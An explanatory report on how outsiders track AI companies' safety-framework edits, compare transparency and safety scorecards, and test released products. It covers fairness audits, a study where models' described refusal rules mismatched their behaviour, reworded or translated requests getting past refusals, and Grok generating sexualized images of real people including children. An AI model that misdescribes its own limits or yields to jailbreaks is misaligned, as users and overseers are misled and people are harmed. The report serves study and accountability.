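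### Similar changes at other companies

OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a provision that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI listed this provision in its changelog but left out a footnote under which smaller or modified versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its threshold for models that speed up AI research, telling readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under the old text, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. The new text drops the figure and the dates and refers only to "historical rates". It also drops the word "can", so a model now reaches the threshold only after someone has used it this way.

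Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is a smaller change than the labels suggest, because Meta must still have strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower before it releases the model. The change may be an improvement if it leads the company to test its safeguards more rigorously. Because Meta stated the change openly, outsiders know which evidence to ask for.

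### Catching the next edit

Companies sometimes edit a framework without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an edited file that was also labeled version 1.1. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", which narrowed the scope of the whole document. Anthropic has published a changelog for its compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

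Outsiders therefore need to save their own copies. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The log can alert a journalist or regulator to a change, but it does not measure how much of a revision the company disclosed. Open Terms Archive does similar work on terms of use, checking 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day. The problem extends beyond AI companies. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) notes that internet platforms often change their policies with little or no direct notice to users.

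SB 53 already requires large developers to justify material changes, but a justification can cover a whole theme and leave out the individual commitments. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Zhu proposes that companies also list each material change and its direction, which could make most of this work unnecessary. A redline, or marked-up copy of the old text, would come close to such a list. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic's redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries left two of them unclear. Readers still had to work out which edits mattered. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

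## Scorecards and surveys that compare companies

A redline can show that a company has weakened a promise, but investors and customers usually also want to know how the company compares with its rivals. Scorecards are meant to show this by combining many indicators into one score or grade per company. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know who gave it, what evidence they used, how they weighted it and what earns a point. Scorecards differ so much in these respects that OpenAI ranked first of 16 companies on one from 2025 and seventh of 13 on another.

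### One hundred questions about disclosure

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Since 2023, a team of university researchers led from Stanford has scored the developers of these models on how much they tell the public. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), applies 100 yes-or-no indicators to each of 13 companies. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems.

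Two team members scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 judgments and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing how much water a company used in training counts as much as publishing the results of its risk tests.

A company earns a point for publishing enough specific information on a subject, whether or not the information is reassuring. IBM published its model's results on a test of harmful output, including a score of 0.85 for discrimination, where higher is better. It would presumably have earned the same point with a score of 0.35. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information, such as the energy used in a rented data center, and naming the supplier that has it. The buyer of a hiring tool can therefore use the index to check whether the developer of the underlying model has published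 risk tests, but not whether the results are good enough.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Most of the best-known developers scored between 26 and 46, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost to build (about $10 million in IBM's case). No company adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, even though a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

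The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product. This fits the view that companies disclose more when someone they depend on is checking. However, Amazon scored only 39, and the index also classes it as selling mainly to businesses.

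### How much transparency fell in 2025

The average had been 58 in 2024, so the index appeared to show a sharp decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, reports the fall but notes that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. The team derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized the model for.

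The set of companies had also changed. The four that joined the index in 2025 averaged 21.5, which pulled down the overall average. According to the published scores, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 5 or 6 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole.

Who prepared the reports also complicates the comparison. In 2025, seven companies filed their own, and the team prepared the other six from public sources. The filed reports averaged 54 points and the team's 25. A company that files can include new information in its report, such as an organization chart that no outsider could find. But the companies that didn't file also seem to be more secretive. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as released code, the companies that filed averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

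Anthropic and Mistral filed their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the other seven of the nine companies fell by less than 2 points, even though the indicators had become harder. Individual scores changed much more, with IBM up 31 points and Meta down 29.

The most convincing evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing some information, because this doesn't depend on how the team wrote or weighted its indicators. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

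A missing point can also mean that the researchers overlooked a document. The team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for the six reports it prepared. The agent found additional information for an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found for an average of 8. People had to check the agent's results because some looked relevant but weren't.

### Letter grades from seven experts

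The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best.

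The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. An overall grade therefore summarizes expert opinion, unlike a Transparency Index score, which is a count of disclosures. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of an A and an F.

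| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D | No |
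| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's scorecard but a C+ in the text of the same report.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have helped them, since it gave the experts evidence they would not otherwise have had and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions but not this one, fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey may have contributed, but the experts also criticized xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexualized images of minors.

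Fairness enters the index mainly through general benchmarks, so the grades say little about whether a hiring tool would treat women and men alike.

### How value judgments affect the grades

All six domains count equally toward the overall score, so existential safety, or preparation for extreme risks from future AI, makes up a sixth of it. No company got more than a D+ in this domain. Without it, Anthropic's overall grade would be between a B- and a B. Readers who think these risks are remote might prefer that grade, while those who think they outweigh everything else could reasonably regard all nine companies as failing.

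Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute thus treats a position in a policy debate as evidence of responsible conduct, although a company could oppose the ban and still test its models carefully.

Military work raises a similar problem. The institute added it as an indicator under current harms in this edition. Its evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defense work, but on different terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said "choices about deployment and usage are not our business."

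According to the institute, the experts explicitly considered military work only when assessing Anthropic. They credited its limits but criticized what they called "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its Claude model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved.

The experts had little guidance on how to grade any of this. The scale for current harms runs from no meaningful safety failures to widespread ones, and it doesn't mention defense contracts. One expert might believe that democratic countries need the best AI for their armed forces, and give Anthropic credit for setting limits. Another might consider any help with targeting a serious harm. They could grade the same evidence differently without either making a factual mistake.

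Either view would be easier to defend if the experts applied it to all six companies. They may have done so without saying so in their comments, but readers can't check because the grades are confidential. The effect on the ranking is probably small. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, and its overall score would have fallen by only 0.17 even if every expert had lowered its grade for current harms by a full letter.

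The choice of experts also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. The institute says it chose its panelists for their expertise and checked for conflicts of interest. Neither point shows whether the grades are right. People who worry about a risk may know more about it, but a panel with more varied views would make the grades more persuasive to skeptics.

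Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. The complaint is partly justified, because one indicator scores companies on whether they prevent customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also lost marks for having no published safety framework, and it could publish one without changing how it releases its models.

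By contrast, companies with downloadable flagship models scored higher on the Transparency Index, averaging 50 points against 35 for the rest. Mistral scored 18 for a model whose weights it had not released.

### Checking specific pledges

Reviewers can avoid some arguments about values by checking whether companies have kept their promises. In 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI safety, which 16 companies eventually signed. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored those companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 52%.

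When a scorecard grades a company against its own promises, the company can hardly call the standard unfair, but it can dispute what the promises require. A pledge to invest in security, for example, doesn't specify how much or what kind, so the scorers have to decide that when they write the indicators.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. If those 11 scored zero, the other five averaged about 54%. A company with a zero may still have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps because it worries about helping attackers. The study shows that most companies gave the public no way to check whether they kept this promise.

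The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reviewed a narrower pledge, the AI Elections Accord. Technology companies that signed it in February 2024 promised to help counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A pledge tied to one election year is easier to review than an open-ended one because it has a deadline. Reviewers can list the labels, detection tools and public campaigns that companies announced, but they need the companies' own figures to tell how much deceptive content those measures caught and missed.

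### Broader surveys and the missing human rights assessments

Some surveys cover many more companies in less detail. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their contribution to social and environmental goals, follows 200 technology companies, including many that don't build advanced models. It has found no company among them with a comprehensive human rights assessment of AI. Microsoft, however, reports that it has commissioned two human rights assessments.

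Both statements can be true, because Microsoft is describing work it has paid for, while the Alliance is describing what it can find and what meets its standard. A human rights impact assessment examines how a company's activities affect people's rights, such as privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination. An assessment might not count if the company keeps it private or publishes only a short summary. It might also cover only one product or country, which could make it useful to the people affected but not comprehensive.

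The disagreement is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft neglects human rights, and Microsoft's statement is weak evidence that it has dealt with the risks. To judge either claim, an outsider would need to know which products each assessment covered, who carried it out, whether they consulted affected people and what Microsoft changed as a result. Assessors of a hiring tool would need to consider rejected applicants as well as the employers who bought it.

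The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative surveys companies about how they govern AI, using a questionnaire based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It is meant for companies that use AI as well as those that build it, so it could include a bank that buys the hiring tool. This is valuable because the bank decides whether a recruiter checks the tool's recommendations, and a scorecard of developers would not cover the bank. But a questionnaire mostly records what companies say about themselves, and companies with good policies have more reason to answer.

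### Why the rankings differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear on both of the large indexes and in SaferAI's earlier study of written safety frameworks.

| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 46 (4th of 13) | 35 (7th) | 41 (5th) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.66 (1st of 9) | 2.28 (2nd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| SaferAI's framework scores | About 35% (1st of 12) | About 33% (2nd) | 20% |

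The rankings differ partly because the indexes cover different companies. Anthropic is fourth on the Transparency Index, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which the AI Safety Index covers. Among the eight companies on both indexes, Anthropic is first on both. The two indexes rank these eight in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order.

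OpenAI's rank depends more on what each scorecard measures. On the Transparency Index, it matched Anthropic in the sections on risks (60%) and on measures to reduce them (80%), but scored zero on basic information about the model, access to it and the computing power used in training. The AI Safety Index gives much more weight to risk testing, where OpenAI is strong. OpenAI also came first when Jennifer Wang's team assessed companies' commitments on safety and security. For a customer who wants to know how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, those results matter more than OpenAI's seventh place.

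DeepSeek shows the same effect in reverse. It ranked fourth of the eight companies covered by both indexes on the Transparency Index, partly because it published details of how it trained its model, but seventh on the AI Safety Index, where it lost marks for having no safety framework of its own.

The scorecards share some sources, so agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation. The AI Safety Index uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI in its safety frameworks domain. Both large indexes also draw on the same model cards, policies and research papers. If a company's documents make it look better than it is, all of its scores could be too high.

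The scorecards' coverage is also limited. Microsoft has published one of the most detailed accounts of how it reviews products before release, but it declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index and is not among the nine companies on the AI Safety Index. Nvidia, Apple and Cohere also declined to take part in the Transparency Index. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

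### Whether scorecards reward disclosure instead of good conduct

Critics can object that these scorecards, like SaferAI's study, reward good writing over good conduct. A company that publishes a weak risk threshold earns a point on the Transparency Index, while one that applies a strict threshold privately earns none. Companies also have an incentive to write whatever the scorers are looking for.

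There is some evidence that companies tailor their answers to the scorecard. In 2025, the Transparency Index gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every IBM answer followed their format. Companies can also raise their scores by discussing them with the index's team. After seeing their initial results, companies corrected or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points, almost twice the gap between Anthropic and Google. A company with staff to spare for this work may therefore score higher than an equally open company without them.

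Wan and colleagues, who designed the index, accept part of the objection. They say earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, so they made several indicators stricter. For example, a company that says others can reproduce its tests must now publish the code and prompts. They also present the index as a measure of transparency, which they value because other people can use the information to hold companies accountable. On that view, IBM may write for the score as long as what it writes is true and specific. IBM was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, and researchers can use that detail whatever IBM's motives were.

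The Future of Life Institute goes further by including benchmark results and reported incidents, so a company with good documents can still get a bad grade. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for instance, scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute concedes that it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses too little.

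Expert grading can also penalize honesty. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It said that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts criticized this, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess such risks earlier. The criticism seems fair, but a rival with the same practice could have avoided it by leaving the question blank. On the Transparency Index, a company still earns the point for an unflattering disclosure. Scorers who want candid answers could score a blank no higher than the worst plausible answer, though this would be harsh on companies with good reasons for confidentiality.

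The evidence that scoring changes companies' behavior is strongest for disclosure. During the 2024 Transparency Index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. Companies also disclosed more about how they protect model weights. Jennifer Wang's team found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject, and the 2025 Transparency Index later found that 8 of 13 had disclosed their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the companies and criteria differ, and they measure what companies disclosed about their security, not how good it was.

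The AI Safety Index is explicitly meant to put reputational pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered the survey. He has an interest in saying so, and he did not identify any decision the index had changed. The four highest-scoring companies on the index have all weakened earlier commitments to pause development, even though they knew the institute would grade them again.

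Companies can also respond to a demanding scorecard by no longer taking part. The share of companies that agreed to file a report for the Transparency Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Five large members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very high one.

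A scorecard has even less influence where disclosure could be expensive. Companies have been secretive about their training data in all three editions, and in 2025 eight of the 13 earned no points for describing its basic properties. Many are fighting copyright lawsuits in which those details could be used against them. The EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of training data, so future editions of the index may show whether a legal duty makes companies more open.

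## Testing released products against the stated principles

To find out whether a hiring tool treats women and men alike, someone has to run applications through it and count its mistakes for each group. A bank can't get this information from a scorecard. Companies test their own products but choose which results to release. Outsiders with access to the product can also test it, and they can publish results that the company would have withheld.

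### From a principle to a measurement

A tester needs a requirement specific enough that a product could fail it, such as that a hiring tool reject qualified women and qualified men at similar rates. If the company has published such a requirement, the tester should use it.

The tester then chooses which groups and tasks to test. A tool can treat women and men alike on average and still fail older women, or applicants writing in a second language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect, a drop that testing only in standard Slovenian would have missed.

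Measuring wrongful rejections requires a right answer for each application, so the tester needs experienced recruiters to rate the applications independently, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper design uses pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. The pairs show whether a woman's name changes the outcome, but they can't show whether the tool undervalues people who have taken career breaks, which women do more often, because a break would appear in both applications.

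The sample should resemble the applications the tool handles in practice. The tester should also say in advance how large a gap would count as a failure, since a company can fairly object if the tester picks the threshold after seeing the results.

### How many cases a fairness test needs

Suppose the tester runs the applications of 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women through the tool, which wrongly rejects 20 of the men (4%) and 40 of the women (8%). The gap is 4 percentage points, but another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different figure. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples:

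gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The square root is about 0.015, so the margin is 2.9 points either way.

| Cases per group | Wrongful rejections (men, women) | 95% interval for the gap | Rules out equal treatment? | Rules out a gap of 2 points or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4, 8 | about −3 to 11 points | No | No |
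| 500 | 20, 40 | about 1 to 7 points | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 80, 160 | about 2.5 to 5.5 points | Yes | Yes |

With 100 cases per group, the result is compatible with a tool that slightly favors women. With 500, the tester can say with some confidence that the tool makes more mistakes about women. But if the company's limit is 2 points, the tester still hasn't shown a breach, because the true gap could be 1.5 points. Ruling out a gap within the limit would take about 1,100 cases per group, assuming the error rates stayed the same.

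If the company never stated a limit, no sample is large enough to show that it broke its rules. For example, a product with a proven gap of 4 points could comply with Microsoft's 2022 goal of minimizing disparities if the team had tried to reduce the gap. The tester can still argue that 4 points is unfair, or compare the result with a legal standard, but that would be criticizing the product or the rule, not showing that anyone ignored the rule.

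Comparing many groups also raises the risk of false findings. If a tool treats all groups equally, a tester who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold should still expect about one to look like a real difference by chance. Testers can reduce this risk by naming the main comparison in advance and repeating any surprising result with new applications.

### Audits that follow their own leads

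Many testers choose their cases as they go. They try a few, notice a weakness, try more of the same kind and stop when they are convinced. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 cases this way. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here, because a tester who checks after every case and can continue indefinitely will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong.

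An auditor can treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose a hiring tool should be right at least 90% of the time for every sizable group, and the auditor suspects that it is right only 70% of the time for people with career breaks. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and draws cases at random from that group. An error is three times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 90%, so each error triples the stake. Each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.78 (70 ÷ 90). The auditor can announce a failure as soon as the stake reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks the results. Four errors in the first nine cases would bring the stake to about $23.

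Searching for difficult cases makes small audits much more useful to outsiders with little money. One proven weakness is enough to show that a product isn't reliable for everyone, but a product may pass simply because the auditor looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can certify a product only if the auditor's search would eventually find any weakness that exists. An audit that searches for difficult cases also doesn't measure the product's average performance.

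### Gender Shades and what companies changed

The best-known outside test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They reported results for four groups defined by both skin type and gender.

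No company's software misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. An average over all 1,270 portraits would have hidden most of this difference.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results came out, and reported the new results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

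| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and the errors had fallen most for the group the audit had shown to be worst served. This is some of the strongest evidence that outside testing changes products. It would be stronger if Raji and Buolamwini had earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, which would show how much those companies had improved without being named. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect the second time, so some of the gain may be specific to portraits like these.

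None of the three companies had published a limit on the gap between groups, so the audit could not show that they had broken a rule. This hardly mattered with a gap of 20 points or more. A stated threshold matters much more when the gap is 4 points and the company can plausibly call it acceptable.

In 2019, the US standards institute NIST found similar problems in a related technology, face recognition, which judges whether two photos show the same person. Many of the 189 algorithms it tested produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face software that infer gender, age and emotional state, linking the decision to its Responsible AI Standard. Outsiders could easily check whether the features were still available.

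### Who publishes fairness results now

General-purpose models are harder to test than a gender classifier because they have so many uses. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at who reports such tests and in how much detail. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 sources from after release, of which 152 came entirely from third parties. They also interviewed people at companies and nonprofits that develop models.

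The researchers scored the reports in seven categories: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labor of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result explained well enough that readers could understand how the developer had obtained it.

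First-party reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party work on these seven subjects, so nearly every evaluation they found would cover at least one, but they included developers' release reports even if those covered none. The scores are therefore a better guide to where readers can find detailed evidence on bias than to who tests more carefully. They also measure how much a report discloses rather than the quality of the test.

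Reuel and colleagues found that first-party reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. The quarterly averages for bias reporting are erratic, falling from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then jumping to 1.09 in the third, when the sample contained only 11 models. Individual companies' scores are more convincing because they don't depend on which companies released a model that quarter. Meta scored 3 on bias reporting for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and no more than 1 for any of the four later Llama releases in the study. Google scored 3 for Gemini 1.5, 0 for Gemini 2.0 and 1 for Gemini 2.5. xAI scored 0 in all seven categories.

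A company with a poorly rated safety framework can still do well on these scores. Cohere came last in SaferAI's study of written frameworks, but its average score of 1.83 for reporting on bias was among the highest.

The interviews suggest why companies report so little. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". They added that companies often run these evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business figures or is legally required. Another interviewee blamed a lack of good methods. That is a fair explanation for privacy but a weaker one for environmental costs, which developers used to report in more detail. The interview sample was small, so these remarks help explain the pattern but don't show how common such attitudes are.

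Third parties with access to a model can test its answers for bias, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, what the model cost, what equipment trained it and who labeled the data under what conditions. Only 12% of first-party reports included any information about this labeling work. Even developers may lack some of the facts. For example, one nonprofit found its energy use hard to calculate because companies that rent out computing power won't always disclose where their data centers are.

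Stanford HAI found a similar imbalance in developers' use of shared benchmarks. Almost all leading developers report results on the same tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. But in its table of seven well-known models and nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, including a social bias benchmark called BBQ, most of the entries were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. The developers do run internal tests, but each company designs its own, so outsiders can't compare the results. A shared fairness benchmark would only partly solve this because, according to the report, a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a tool for medical diagnosis.

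### Asking a model about its own rules

Testers who can't find a precise rule in a company's documents might ask the model for one. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this with four models from 2024 and 2025. For each of 45 categories of potentially harmful requests, Mittal asked each model when it would refuse, when it would comply and whether the wording of the request mattered. Mittal then sent requests from those categories in new conversations, so that the earlier answers couldn't influence the results, and calculated how often each model's behavior matched its description across 47,496 observations.

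The scores ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.3 to 0.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini, where 1 would mean that a model's behavior perfectly matched the rules it described. The o4-mini score excludes the 29% of categories for which it gave no usable description. Most mismatches came from models that described a rule as absolute and then complied with requests that broke it. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, described a blanket refusal to write material promoting a religion, then wrote a Facebook post in praise of Hinduism when asked. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded or translated versions.

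These mismatches matter to users who rely on what a chatbot tells them about its limits. They are poor evidence that a company broke its rules, because a model's description of its policy is generated text that nobody at the company approved. DeepSeek may never have had a rule against religious posts, which most people would see little harm in. Mittal's questions also demanded precise commitments, which may have pushed the models toward absolute answers. Mittal acknowledges that the study measures only declared rules.

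The scoring also has some weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3.1 classified all the descriptions, including its own. A second model, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of these classifications, and most of the disagreements were about o4-mini. A tester could keep the comparison and drop the weakest step by starting from the company's published rules, such as its usage policy. The result would then be direct evidence of whether the product follows those rules.

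### What can differ between the test and ordinary use

Mittal accessed the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and gave them a one-line instruction to be helpful. Azure's own content filter blocked some requests before they reached o4-mini, and the study counted these as refusals, so some of o4-mini's apparent caution may come from the filter. The same model in another company's app will have different filters and much longer instructions, and may behave differently. Testing the finished product gives the most relevant results, but testers can seldom tell which component caused a failure.

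Tests can also be too easy. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good or very good safety ratings under normal use, but that every model tested was less safe when testers tried to get around the safeguards. A company that promises protection against determined misuse should be judged on the second result.

A product may also change after the test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, while the service kept the same name. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its filters. A clean test result from the week before, though accurate at the time, would not have applied to the updated product. Testers can reduce the problem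 by recording dates, using a fixed version where the company offers one and repeating the test regularly. Companies don't always announce updates, so testers may not know when to repeat the test.

Access is often the first obstacle. A company that sells its hiring tool only to employers can decline to sell it to a researcher. Even when anyone can use a product, its terms often prohibit automated queries or attempts to get around safeguards, which a serious test may require. The company can close the account of a tester who breaks those terms. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith. Evaluators with privileged access avoid some of these obstacles but accept other conditions.

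Reuel and colleagues found that most third-party evaluations covered popular American models such as GPT-4 and Llama, followed by Chinese ones. A less prominent company could make the same promises as the developers of these models and face hardly any outside testing.

### Child safety, where the law limits testing

Outsiders can't directly test for one of the worst harms, sexual images of children, because generating them on purpose is illegal in the United States, even to find out whether a product will do it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that some developers test related but legal requests instead, and that others avoid such testing entirely.

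Researchers can still study the danger indirectly. Kale and colleagues trained small image models on photos of people with a certain hair color and photos of people with glasses, but left out anyone who had both.

The models could still produce people with both features. One model could do so more than a quarter of the time with only 250 photos of people with glasses in its training data. In the same way, a model might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content, even if the developer had removed every abusive image from its training data.

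Because direct testing is off limits, the developer's own account of its safeguards matters more than usual. Kale and colleagues looked for such accounts in the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 discussed child sexual abuse material, while the card for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 covered explicit content in general. The other six cards covered neither subject. Midjourney, Pika, Luma, Runway's Gen 4.5 and xAI's Grok Imagine had no card. As with the scorecards, a developer may have safeguards that it hasn't disclosed.

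### Grok's sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would, on request, alter photos of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexualized poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit. Such counts depend on judging people's ages from pictures, but the failure would be serious even if the true number were much lower.

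Millions of users can expose failures that are too rare for a test to find. If a product fails once in 10,000 requests, a test of 2,000 requests has an 82% chance of finding nothing, while ten million requests would produce about 1,000 failures. Grok's failure doesn't seem to have been rare, since simple prompts were enough to cause it. A small test using photos of consenting adults would probably have revealed it before release, without breaking any law on images of children.

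X first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that at the start of January, X's Safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. By January 15, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, welcomed this but continued the formal investigation it had opened three days earlier.

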